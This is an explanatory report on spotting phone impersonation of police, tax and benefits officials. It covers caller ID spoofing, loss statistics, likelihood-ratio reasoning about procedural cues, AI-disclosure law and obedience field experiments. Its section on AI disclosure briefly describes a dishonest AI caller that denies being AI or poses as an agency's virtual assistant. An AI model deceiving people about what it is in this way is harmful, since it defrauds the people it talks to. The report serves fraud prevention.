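# Detecting AI impersonation of officials: breaches of procedure, caller authentication and the evidence for each

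## What an impersonator has to fake, and what the target needs to know

Authority impersonation means falsely claiming to be, or to act for, an official, an institution or a superior whom the target would normally obey. Impersonators pose as police officers, tax officials, bank fraud teams, ministers or senior managers, usually to get money, personal information or access to an account. The practice is far older than AI, but software can now generate the voice and even conduct the whole conversation, so a convincing voice is weaker evidence of a caller's identity than it once was.

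Without relying on how the caller sounds, the target can compare the contact with how the real authority gets in touch, makes requests, takes payment and lets people verify its identity. Any departure from that practice is a procedural deviation. The target can also seek proof of identity that a voice cannot supply, for example through a callback, which means hanging up and ringing the authority on a number found independently.

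### Four questions about one call

Take an invented case. A woman's phone rings and displays the number of her local police station. A man gives a name and a badge number, tells her that she has missed a court date and that there is a warrant for her arrest, and offers to have it withdrawn if she pays today. He answers her questions without hesitation. The story is a common one: according to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), the bureau received 6,833 complaints about missed jury duty or court dates between January 2025 and July 2026. The woman has four things to find out:

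1. Is the speaker a human or a machine?
2. Does the call come from the number shown?
3. Is the caller the person or body he claims to be?
4. Is that person or body entitled to make this request?

It is easy to run these together, because in an ordinary honest call the answers all agree. In a dishonest one they come apart.

Even if the target knows that the speaker is human, they can't tell whether the call comes from the number on their phone. A fraudster in a rented office can talk to them live while the phone displays a police station's number. And an AI voice wouldn't prove fraud, since a real court might use one to remind jurors of a date.

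A call from an official's real number can still come from an impersonator. For example, someone who had taken over a sergeant's mobile service through a SIM swap would be calling from the sergeant's number. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines a SIM swap as a criminal tricking a mobile company into transferring a victim's phone service to a device in the criminal's possession.

Even a genuine officer may have no right to make the request. If the man on the phone really does work at the station but wants the "fine" in gift cards, or asks for the woman's banking password, he is exceeding his powers, and perfect proof of his identity would only make her more likely to comply.

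She does not have to take the questions in order, however. The FBI advises that law enforcement and government authorities never phone members of the public to demand payment. If her police force follows that rule, a demand for payment is reason enough to end the call, whoever or whatever is speaking. But a call that follows procedure may still be fake, because an impersonator may ask for nothing unusual at first. In that case, only an identity check would expose him.

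### Terms

Pretexting is using an invented identity and situation to get someone to give information or take an action; the missed court date is a pretext. Phishing is deceiving someone by message to obtain information or access, and vishing is doing the same by voice call, whether the voice is human or AI-generated. Usage varies. The FBI groups deceptive emails, texts and telephone calls together as "phishing/spoofing", while MeriTalk, a news site, uses "vishing" for AI-generated voice messages in its account of the FBI's figures.

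Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a number or name that the caller has no right to use. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. An AI caller is an AI system that conducts the conversation itself. Voice clones and AI callers can be used separately. A person can speak through a clone of a minister's voice, and an AI caller can use a stock voice that resembles nobody the target knows.

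### What AI changes

A voice clone would add little to the invented police call, because the woman has never heard the officer and any calm adult voice would work. Cloning matters when the target knows the voice, as an employee may know a director's. The FBI describes scammers using cloned voices to request company wire payments and, in "distress" scams, to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims claimed to have lost more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025.

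Fluent live answers matter more to someone posing as an official the target doesn't know. A recording fails as soon as the target asks which court issued the warrant, whereas an AI caller can reply, adjust the story and carry on. Targets therefore lose a cue they could once use to detect automated calls, though a competent human liar could already answer such questions.

AI also lets an impersonator make more calls, because an operator can run many copies of an AI caller at once, while a human impersonator holds one conversation at a time. The FBI reports a similar pattern in investment fraud, where criminals use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. It gives no comparable count for telephone calls by supposed officials.

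AI calls are also cheap for the same reason. Criminals have needed a lot of labour to talk to their targets. According to the FBI, cryptocurrency investment schemes depend largely on trafficked people whom criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia force to work. An AI caller replaces that labour with computing and telephone time. The FBI's reports don't give the cost of such a call, so the size of the saving is uncertain, but there is clearly a saving. When an extra call costs little, an impersonator can afford to try people who will probably refuse and to keep talking to those who hesitate.

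The FBI warns that scammers can now use AI to appear as officials on video calls, although some still use fake police uniforms and mock government offices instead.

### Why a phone displays a false number

An impersonator can fake the number on the woman's screen without AI. The number is sent with the call, and the telephone network was not built to prove that it is genuine. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) traces this weakness to the way carriers used to deal with one another. They trusted each other to pass on accurate information about where a call came from, and none of them checked it cryptographically. This worked while the companies were few and easy to identify, and while the law could punish one that misbehaved.

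Internet calling ended those conditions. A business that is not a traditional carrier, and may be outside the country whose numbers it uses, can now offer voice service and pass calls to the rest of the network. When a call crosses between the old network and the internet, a gateway attaches whatever identity information it has received. If the original number is false, each later operator may pass it along in good faith, and the recipient's phone displays it.

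Caller ID spoofing requires no skill on the caller's part. The Iowa Attorney General warns consumers that spoofing services let a customer choose any name and number to appear on the recipient's screen. Europol's *Position Paper on Caller ID Spoofing*, published in 2025, describes criminal networks that sell spoofing as a service to other criminals, often from outside the country they target. It also cites the Finnish operator Elisa, which found in July 2021 that up to 90% of the calls arriving from abroad on weekdays were fraudulent, and that most of the attackers displayed local Finnish numbers.

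A ban on every mismatch between caller and number would catch honest callers too. Peterson and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who rings a patient from a personal mobile and wants the surgery's number to appear, and a call centre that displays the number of the company it works for. An archived fact sheet from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, lists an exemption from the federal spoofing rules for authorised activities of law enforcement agencies. A real detective may therefore lawfully display a number that is not his, so a false number is weaker evidence of an impersonator than it first appears.

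Telephone companies have since begun to sign calling numbers digitally, but *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature does not authenticate the caller's identity. It is relevant to the second of the four questions but does not answer the third.

### Losses and complaints

Two US agencies publish the most detailed official figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud reports from the public, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about crime involving the internet or other technology. The FTC (2026) puts reported losses from all imposter scams, including impersonation of businesses, at $3.5 billion in 2025. The figures for impersonation of officials are smaller, and both agencies show them rising.

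| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | January 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to government impersonators, FTC | $789 million | about $920 million | not published |
| Losses to government impersonators, FBI and, for the last column, FBI | $405.6 million | $797.9 million | more than $1.6 billion |
| Complaints about government impersonators, same FBI sources | 17,367 | 32,424 | nearly 61,000 |

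Losses reported to the FBI almost doubled in a year, mainly because more people complained. The average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,400 to about $24,600. If the September 2026 warning counts the same kind of case as the annual report, the first seven months of 2026 brought roughly 28,500 complaints and $800 million in losses, as much as in all of 2025.

Average losses vary widely by pretext. In the FBI figures for January 2025 to July 2026, cases about jury duty or a missed court date cost about $5,000 per complaint. The average was about $77,000 when the impersonator posed as a foreign police force or diplomatic mission and threatened people who had ties to that country. People aged 60 and over made about a quarter of the government impersonation complaints in the FBI data for 2025 but bore just over half of the losses.

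Adding the two agencies' totals would be a mistake, because the FTC database also takes in reports from other law enforcement agencies and the same case may appear in both. The agencies also measure different mixtures of fraud. The FTC attributes part of a 40% rise in government imposter reports to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which have little to do with voice calls. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate of how many people scams affect.

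The category "government impersonation" also does not cover every authority that people obey. The FTC counts fraudsters who pose as banks under business impersonation, which had nearly $1 billion in reported losses in 2025. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. If a fraudster poses as a chief executive to obtain a wire transfer, it classifies the crime as business email compromise, a category with $3 billion in losses that also includes many frauds in which no one poses as a superior.

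These figures count only the losses and cases that people chose to report. In congressional testimony, the FTC cites research by K. B. Anderson (2021), who found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The true losses are therefore much larger, but nobody knows by how much. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the FTC estimates the true losses from all types of fraud against people aged 60 and over at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

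There is still less evidence on the use of AI. In the FBI report for 2025, 260 of the 32,424 government impersonation complaints were labelled "AI related", with losses of $7.1 million, less than one per cent of both the complaints and the money lost. The label means only that the information reported mentions AI, so the count misses victims who never suspected the caller was AI and may include people who wrongly blamed it.

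The FBI suspects that complaints undercount the use of AI in scams. AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. The gap could equally mean that most of those scams used no AI. Complaint data cannot show which explanation is right, because the people complaining usually had no way to tell whether AI was used.

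## When a breach of procedure is good evidence of a fake

The woman in the invented police call doesn't need to judge the voice if she knows how her police force behaves. Many authorities publish some of this information, usually as a list of things they never do. She can rely on such a list more if impersonators often break its rules and genuine callers rarely do.

### Kinds of procedural deviation

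The rules that US agencies publish, together with police warnings, cover six kinds of departure from normal procedure:

- Wrong channel. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security and Scam Awareness* (2023) includes a promise never to text or email images of an employee's official identification. A caller who texts a photograph of a badge to prove who he is has therefore done something the real agency, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, has ruled out.
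- A threat or request outside the body's powers. The IRS (2025), the US tax agency, states that it will never threaten to have a taxpayer arrested for not paying.
- Unusual payment. If someone owes money to Social Security, the agency posts a letter with payment options and appeal rights. It accepts payment only through the government site Pay.gov, through online bill pay, or by cheque or money order through its offices, according to agency wording reproduced in New Mexico State University's *SSN Scams*. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Unexpected Call or Message?* (2025) adds that officials and law enforcement agents never collect money at anyone's door.
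- Demanded secrecy. VSAFE's *Social Security-related Scams*, a US government page, tells readers that Social Security will never demand secrecy or tell them to move money to protect it.
- Refusal to be checked. The IRS does not demand tax without letting the taxpayer question or appeal the amount, in the wording that Huntington University's *Consumer Alerts on Tax Scams* (2018) reposted. VSAFE also advises anyone in doubt to hang up and ring Social Security's own number, so a caller who insists that the target stay on the line is resisting a check that the government recommends.
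- A move to another app. The Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert* passes on an FBI warning about impersonators of senior US officials. They use AI-generated voices and texts to win the target's trust, then send links that lead to another platform and can steal login details.

A change of app is weaker evidence than the others because the alert cites no rule about which apps senior officials use, and a real official may prefer a private one.

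An unexpected call from Social Security or the IRS is not in itself a breach of procedure. Social Security "may call you in some situations", according to text reposted in Brays Oaks Management District's *Protect Yourself from Social Security Scams* (2020), and the IRS says only that it will "generally" mail a bill first. A target who remembers these rules as "the tax office never phones" will suspect honest callers. IRS rules do forbid calls that demand immediate payment by a particular method, such as a gift card.

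The rules also don't carry over from one agency to another. The Social Security Administration's *What Are Social Security-Related Scams?* lists a threat to seize a bank account among scammers' tactics, but the IRS can legally seize money from a bank account.

### How much a cue is worth

The strength of a cue depends on how much more common it is in fake contacts than in genuine ones. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

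likelihood ratio = (share of fake contacts that show the cue) ÷ (share of genuine contacts that show the cue)

The odds of a fake after the target notices the cue are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the cue carries no information.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that an office receives 1,000 contacts from people who say they represent an authority, and that 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. The odds that any one contact is fake are 1 to 9. A certain cue appears in 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine contacts, so its likelihood ratio is 12. The cue therefore appears in 60 fakes and 45 genuine contacts, and about 57% of those 105 contacts are fake.

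Although the cue is twelve times as common in fraud, genuine contacts outnumber fakes nine to one, so the 5% of genuine contacts that show the cue bring that figure down. If only 10 of the 1,000 contacts were fake, the same cue would flag 6 fakes and about 50 genuine contacts, and just 11% of the flagged contacts would be fake.

Impersonators can read the published lists too. Suppose they learn the procedure, and the cue now appears in only 10% of fakes. It then flags 10 fakes and the same 45 genuine contacts, so the share of fakes among flagged contacts drops to 18%. The absence of the cue, such as a caller never asking for gift cards, also becomes hardly a reason for trust. Before the impersonators adapted, 4.5% of unflagged contacts were fake; afterwards 9.5% are, almost the same as the 10% the office would have assumed without checking anything.

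A cue that genuine callers almost never show remains much better evidence after impersonators adapt. Suppose they have adapted as before, but only 0.1% of genuine contacts show the cue. The check now flags 10 fakes and about one genuine contact, and 92% of the flagged contacts are fake. It misses most of the fraud, but the cue is still strong evidence when it appears.

This is why a promise about the agency's own conduct is more useful than a description of criminals. In an earlier version of the Social Security Administration's *What Are Social Security-Related Scams?*, the agency promised that it would never demand secrecy or send direct messages on social media. It now presents much of the same material as a list of what scammers will do, which covers only the top half of the ratio, the scammers' behavior. One item on the list is that scammers use the real names of government employees,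 but the employees use those names too. However, The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the agency still says it will never demand secrecy or ask people to move money to a "protected" account.

Several cues together are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their ratios is correct only if one cue doesn't make another more likely, among either fakes or genuine contacts. Fraudsters' cues tend to occur together. A caller who asks for cash by courier will probably also ask the target to keep it secret, so the request for secrecy adds less evidence than its own ratio suggests.

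Weak evidence can be enough to act on. An 18% chance of fraud would not justify accusing the caller, but it easily justifies a callback, which delays a genuine official by a few minutes. Only experiments can show whether people under pressure act on the cues they notice.

### Cues that are free to imitate, and cues the fraud needs

Many details that make a caller seem official are easy to copy, so they should not reassure the target. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, warns that a scammer may offer a name, a badge number and a telephone number to gain trust. The Social Security Administration warns that scammers may also use pictures of credentials and spoofed numbers, including those of local police departments.

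Mistakes are just as easy to remove. The Boston alert lists odd spelling, poor grammar and glitches in an AI voice as signs to look for. Such flaws are worth noticing, but any competent language model can correct the spelling and better speech software removes the glitches, so their absence is only weak evidence that a message or call is genuine.

Real authorities also ask for money, so a request for payment does not by itself expose an impersonator. Where the payment goes is better evidence. Money paid through the real Pay.gov goes to the government, so an impersonator who wants it has to direct the payment elsewhere. The Social Security Administration says that scammers choose gift cards, cryptocurrency, gold and cash because these are hard to trace.

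An impersonator can change the payment method he demands. The IRS wording from 2018 named prepaid debit cards, gift cards and wire transfers. Social Security's current list also includes cryptocurrency, precious metals and the handover of cash or gold in person, and VSAFE mentions payment apps. A short list of the methods an agency accepts is a better guide than a list of forbidden methods, which has to grow each time criminals find a new one. This depends on the target finding the payment page independently, because a link from the caller may lead to a copy.

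Secrecy and refusal to be checked fall between these extremes, because an impersonator can give them up but takes a risk in doing so. A target who is free to talk may mention the call to a relative or a bank clerk, and one who is allowed to ring the agency will probably learn that it never called. An impersonator can reduce this risk by staging a check. Social Security describes scammers who say they are transferring the call to a law enforcement agent or government official. The target then hears a second voice confirm the first, but still has not reached anyone independently.

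Scammers may also wait before making the fraudulent request. Social Security warns of scammers who build a friendship or romance over time before they offer to help with an investment, and someone impersonating an official could also start with harmless conversation. AI callers let scammers do this with less effort. A caller who passed every earlier check needs to be checked again when they ask for a payment, a password or a login code.

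### False alarms from real agencies

The authorities control how often genuine contacts show a cue, while impersonators control how often fakes do. The authorities' published lists don't include figures for how often staff or contractors break the rules, so the 5% in the example can't be checked against a measured rate. None of the cases below is a plain breach of a written rule, but they show how a genuine contact can look like a fake.

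For decades, IRS revenue officers, who collect overdue tax, called at homes and businesses unannounced. In July 2023 the IRS ended most of these visits, citing staff safety and public confusion, since impostors were also turning up at people's doors. The agency now writes first to arrange a meeting. A surprise visit from someone who wants to discuss a tax debt is now much better evidence of a fake, even though impostors have not changed what they do, because genuine officers make few such visits.

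In a smaller example, Social Security lists links to websites that do not end in ".gov" among the signs of an impostor on social media. The same page sends victims to a "Scam Survival Toolkit" on the Better Business Bureau's site, which is not a government site. This breaks no rule, because the agency marks the link with a disclaimer and its warning concerns social media accounts. But a reader who applied the warning everywhere would wrongly flag the agency's own page as suspicious.

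A detective who lawfully displays a number other than his own can cause the same kind of false alarm.

Agencies can make a breach of procedure better evidence of a fake by committing fewer breaches themselves, without the public having to learn anything new. If an agency cuts the share of its genuine contacts that show the original cue from 5% to 1%, the cue, which is present in 60% of fakes, flags 60 fakes and 9 genuine contacts. The share of flagged contacts that are fake rises from 57% to 87%.

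### When the missing item is proof of identity

The same reasoning applies to authentication, where the warning sign is a caller failing to prove who he is. Take the same 1,000 contacts, again with illustrative figures. A genuine caller who has enrolled in the system, and so has the means to prove who he is, passes 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time he fails because of a flat battery, a software fault or a similar problem. A fake passes 0.1% of the time.

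If all 900 genuine callers have enrolled, 45 of them fail, along with practically all of the 100 fakes, so about 69% of the callers who fail are fake. If only 40% of the genuine callers have enrolled, 540 have no proof to offer and another 18 fail for technical reasons. Fakes then make up only 15% of the failures, although the technology is just as good.

| Warning sign (illustrative figures) | Fakes flagged, of 100 | Genuine flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged that are fake | Likelihood ratio |
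|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, before impersonators learn the procedure | 60 | 45 | 57% | 12 |
| Cue, after they learn it | 10 | 45 | 18% | 2 |
| Failed authentication, all genuine callers enrolled | 99.9 | 45 | 69% | 20 |
| Failed authentication, 40% enrolled | 99.9 | 558 | 15% | 1.6 |

A caller's failure to supply proof is weak evidence of a fake until most genuine callers can supply it. With these figures, about 94% of genuine callers would have to enrol before a caller without proof was more likely to be fake than genuine.

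A successful proof becomes useful much earlier in a system's life than a failed one. Even with 40% enrolment, only about one pass in 3,400 comes from a fake caller. At that stage, a target can put a good deal of trust in a pass, but only as proof of who is calling, and should not treat a failure as evidence of fraud.

Low enrolment across a country also matters less if one authority enrols all its own callers and tells the public so, because the check depends on the share of genuine callers *from that authority* who can prove their identity. If a bank's entire fraud team can do so, a caller who claims to be on the team but cannot is suspect, even if no other bank has joined. Impersonators would have to steal a credential or break the system to pass this check, whereas they can defeat an ordinary cue by reading about the procedure.

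### Whether an undisclosed AI voice is itself a deviation

If genuine authorities always had to disclose that their AI callers were AI, an AI voice that did not identify itself as AI would be a breach of procedure. US law does not always require this disclosure, but EU law requires it in most cases.

The main US rule is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's February 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, confirmed that the phrase covers AI-generated voices, including voice clones, with no exception for software that offers the equivalent of a live agent. The caller needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption, and must state at the start who is responsible for the call. The ruling does not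 require the caller to say that the voice is AI.

Failing to disclose an AI voice is therefore not a deviation under that ruling. Failing to give a name would be, but an impersonator will readily give one. The target can't easily use missing consent as a cue, because few people remember every form on which they agreed to calls. In September 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them, but these are not binding until the commission adopts them.

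The ruling has also lost some of its authority because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin* (June 2025) that federal district courts need not follow an agency's reading of a statute. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argues that this changes little for AI voices, since the word "artificial" is in the statute itself. Requirements that the FCC added to the text are more open to challenge. In February 2026, an appeals court accepted oral consent for telemarketing calls, although the FCC's rules required written consent (Womble Bond Dickinson, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*).

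Political callers have tried to loosen the consent rule. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to let political organisations call mobile phones without consent using artificial voices. When public comment closed that month, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

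Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Providers are the companies or public bodies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that a separate regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and deferred the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period within Article 50, which gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. As of December 2026, both the disclosure and marking duties are in force, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

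In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) calls for an explicit spoken disclosure at the start of a telephone call; a distinctive tone alone is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks, and an AI agent must say on whose behalf it is acting. There is an exception for obvious uses of AI, but the Commission limits it to cases with almost no doubt, which would rarely include a realistic voice on the phone.

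Article 50 binds providers regardless of the legal status of the guidelines explaining it, and that status took longer to settle. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said on 20 July that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

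Police are a partial exception. An AI system that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, may conceal what it is, but one that answers a public police telephone hotline must disclose that it is AI. EU residents therefore cannot conclude that an undisclosed AI voice in a criminal investigation is fake.

In practice, the target has to recognise a voice as AI before its failure to disclose that can count as evidence of a fake. Asking the caller is of limited help. A compliant system will say that it is AI, but a human caller and a dishonest system will both deny it, so a denial doesn't tell the target which of the two she is talking to. An admission is also weak evidence that the call is genuine, because an impersonator's AI caller can introduce itself as the tax office's virtual assistant. That introduction will sound increasingly normal as real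 agencies adopt AI callers that announce themselves.

The Act exempts purely personal use, but the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns someone money as professional, and professional users must label deepfakes, including realistic imitations of a real person's voice. A criminal who makes a living from cloning a minister's voice is therefore legally obliged to tell his victims that the voice is fake, but he won't do so. The Commission's guidelines also mention a form of disclosure that would be harder to abuse, in which an AI agent presents a verifiable electronic credential from a digital identity wallet, showing its identity and what it has authority to do.

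## Field experiments with false authorities

A breach of procedure protects a target only if she notices it and acts on it. To test whether people do this, researchers and auditors have posed as authorities on the telephone and recorded how people responded. Written rules forbade some of the callers' requests, while others were merely ones that a careful person would question.

Field experiments record behaviour, which is better evidence than people's predictions of what they would do. But none of these experiments used an AI caller, and the targets heard either a live human or a recorded message. Ethics rules also kept the stakes low. Nobody lost money, and someone who reads out an email address might still refuse to empty a savings account. Every call was fake, so the experiments measured how often people were fooled, but not how often they would turn away a genuine official.

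### The unknown doctor

The best-known experiment is *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, which Charles Hofling and four colleagues published in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a team member telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg of it. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

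A nurse had four reasons to refuse the order: the caller was a stranger, hospital rules did not allow medication orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to comply. A hidden observer stopped them before any patient received the drug, a harmless placebo. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

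Hofling's team also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one of the 33 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose, because most of them were students, the researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and people answering a questionnaire are not under pressure from an impatient doctor. It can't show how much nurses overestimate their own resistance, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people say they would hang up on a fake official.

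Interviews after the calls showed that about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A warning sign can therefore fail because the target overlooks it or finds an innocent explanation for it, and better knowledge of the rules helps only with the first problem.

The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. Genuine doctors broke the rule against telephone orders so often that a breach was poor evidence that the caller was an impostor.

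The overdose was a reason to refuse any caller, so a nurse who checked the request did not need to verify who was calling.

Hofling's team did not vary the conditions, so the result cannot show how much of the compliance came from respect for doctors and how much from routine, hurry or having nobody to ask.

### A familiar drug and colleagues to consult

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson reported in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* that only two of 18 nurses prepared to give an overdose ordered by telephone. This time the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues.

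Both samples are small, but chance does not plausibly explain a gap this wide. The 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's experiment and from about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, credits the opportunity to discuss the decision with others, but the experiment did not test this separately from the nurses' knowledge of the drug. The doctor's name is the least likely cause, since a name the nurses recognised should have made the caller more believable. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors between the 1960s and the 1970s.

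Both of the more likely causes also apply to requests from supposed officials. Someone who knows what a tax bill or a bank transfer normally involves can judge the request, as a nurse who knows Valium can judge the dose. Someone who is free to talk to a colleague gains time and a second opinion.

However, having colleagues nearby is not enough. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, in which a senior doctor working with the experimenters gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams treating a simulated child. Half of the teams followed it, and their members tended to be worse at challenging one another. Nobody's identity was in doubt, so the simulation is evidence about improper requests, not impersonation.

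### Tax agency staff and a false helpdesk

Auditors found a similar weakness at the IRS. In December 2004 they telephoned 100 managers and employees, posing as helpdesk staff trying to fix a network problem. They asked each person to give their login name and temporarily change their password to one the caller suggested, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005).

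Agency rules forbade staff to share a password with anyone, regardless of position, or to accept a new one that did not come in a sealed envelope. Every employee had to acknowledge the rules before getting access to a system and again each year. Thirty-five of the 100 employees did what the caller asked.

Some of the employees who changed their passwords said they had not known the rules. Others wanted to help, or were having network trouble at the time, which made the caller's story plausible. Some had doubted the caller and looked for his name in the agency's address book without finding it, but changed their passwords anyway.

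Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. Consulting colleagues may have protected the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, but here it made matters worse. A manager who knows no more about the caller than the employee does can make the employee more confident without providing any evidence. Consultation is a real check only if the second person knows the procedure or verifies the caller independently.

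The auditors had run a similar test in 2001, when 71 of 100 employees agreed to change their passwords. In a third test, in 2007, 60% agreed, and only eight of the 102 people contacted reported the request as suspicious, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The inspector general concluded that the agency's corrective actions after the earlier tests "have not been effective", according to CBS News' *Official*. The auditors chose the 2004 sample by judgement, not at random, so some of the difference between years may reflect who was called.

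### Ten recorded calls to 3,000 office phones

A larger experiment compared different pretexts directly. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues chose 3,000 work numbers of staff and faculty at Arizona State University and randomly divided them into ten groups of 300. An automatic dialler rang the numbers during one working week in March 2017. The recipients did not know about the experiment.

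Each call played a recorded message supposedly from the IRS or a university payroll office. The message asked the recipient to press 1 to continue and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system logged whether the recipient entered any digits, but not which ones. It then explained that the call was part of a study and asked whether the recipient had believed the message.

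Some people typed false digits, so Tu and colleagues counted people as "possibly tricked" only if they entered digits and did not later say they had been unconvinced.

| Claimed caller and story | Number or name displayed | Voice | Entered digits, of 300 | Possibly tricked, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, pay withheld | Local number, with "W-2 Administration" | Synthetic, male | 35 | 31 (10.3%) |
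| University, pay withheld | Local number | Synthetic, male | 30 | 21 (7.0%) |
| University, bonus issued | Local number | Synthetic, male | 22 | 18 (6.0%) |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Toll-free number | Synthetic, male | 15 | 12 (4.0%) |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, female | 13 | 10 (3.3%) |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Local number | Synthetic, male | 8 | 6 (2.0%) |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington number | Human, male, American accent | 8 | 6 (2.0%) |
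| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington number | Human, male, Indian accent | 9 | 3 (1.0%) |
| IRS, tax lawsuit | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 6 | 2 (0.7%) |
| IRS, unclaimed tax return | Washington number | Synthetic, male | 2 | 1 (0.3%) |

The last column adds up to 110, not the published 111, because the paper gives two different counts of doubters for the calls with an Indian accent. With either total, about 3.7% of the numbers called produced a possible victim. The share among people who heard the message must have been higher, since most calls went to voicemail.

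The pretext made the clearest difference. Tu and colleagues counted 6 possible victims in 300 IRS calls about a tax lawsuit and 21 in 300 university calls about withheld pay. Both sets of calls used the same voice and a local number with no caller name. The university pretext was therefore between three and four times as effective, and a gap of that size would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. A comparison of two IRS groups with two university groups, also with no caller name, showed a larger gap of 3 in 600 against 39 in 600. That comparison overstates the effect of the pretext because the IRS calls came from a Washington number and the university calls from a local one.

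Most of the difference between the IRS and university calls arose before recipients were asked for a number. Across all the IRS calls, 98 of 2,100 recipients (4.7%) pressed 1 to continue, compared with 158 of 900 (17.6%) for the university calls. Of those who continued, 62% entered digits on the IRS calls and 55% on the university calls. People who recognized the IRS story as false apparently did so at once, and those who continued were no more cautious than people who thought their employer was calling.

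The IRS had spent years warning the public about such calls, which probably explains part of the gap. A message about pay is also more natural on an office phone than a threat of a tax lawsuit. An experiment at a single employer can't separate these explanations, or show whether people outside a university would respond the same way.

The recipients also included 112 people who missed the call, later rang the displayed number and heard the same recorded message. Calling back gave them no protection because the number came from the caller.

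The university's journalism school identified the calls as a scam less than three hours after they began. Later that day it emailed its staff a warning, which reached less than 2% of the sample. It did not contact the IT helpdesk, which the researchers had briefed to handle such reports.

### How much the displayed number mattered

In their abstract, Tu and colleagues name spoofed caller ID as the key factor that had a significant effect, but their tests support a narrower claim.

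The two groups that heard about withheld pay allowed a direct test of a familiar caller name. When the phone displayed "W-2 Administration", after the form on which US employers report wages, 31 of 300 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 of 300 without the name. If the name had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant, with or without a correction for running seven tests.

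The test does not prove that a displayed name is harmless either. If the name did raise the rate from 7% to 10.3%, an experiment with 300 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the increase. The display was also less convincing than a real spoofed contact might be. The researchers asked the university's telephone office to add an invented department to the directory instead of spoofing anyone's number, and the screen still showed the prefix that marked an outside call.

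One other test of the display did reach significance after the correction. A toll-free number produced 12 possible victims among 300 people who heard the tax lawsuit message, and a Washington number produced 2. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the area code matters in one kind of tax scam, and stronger evidence that the choice of authority matters. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* repeats the warning about caller ID but calls the impersonation of an internal department the most significant finding, an emphasis that fits the statistics better.

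In their comments, three recipients who had believed the university calls mentioned the caller ID as a reason, although none of the numbers belonged to the university. Three others said they had doubted the calls because the number was not a university one.

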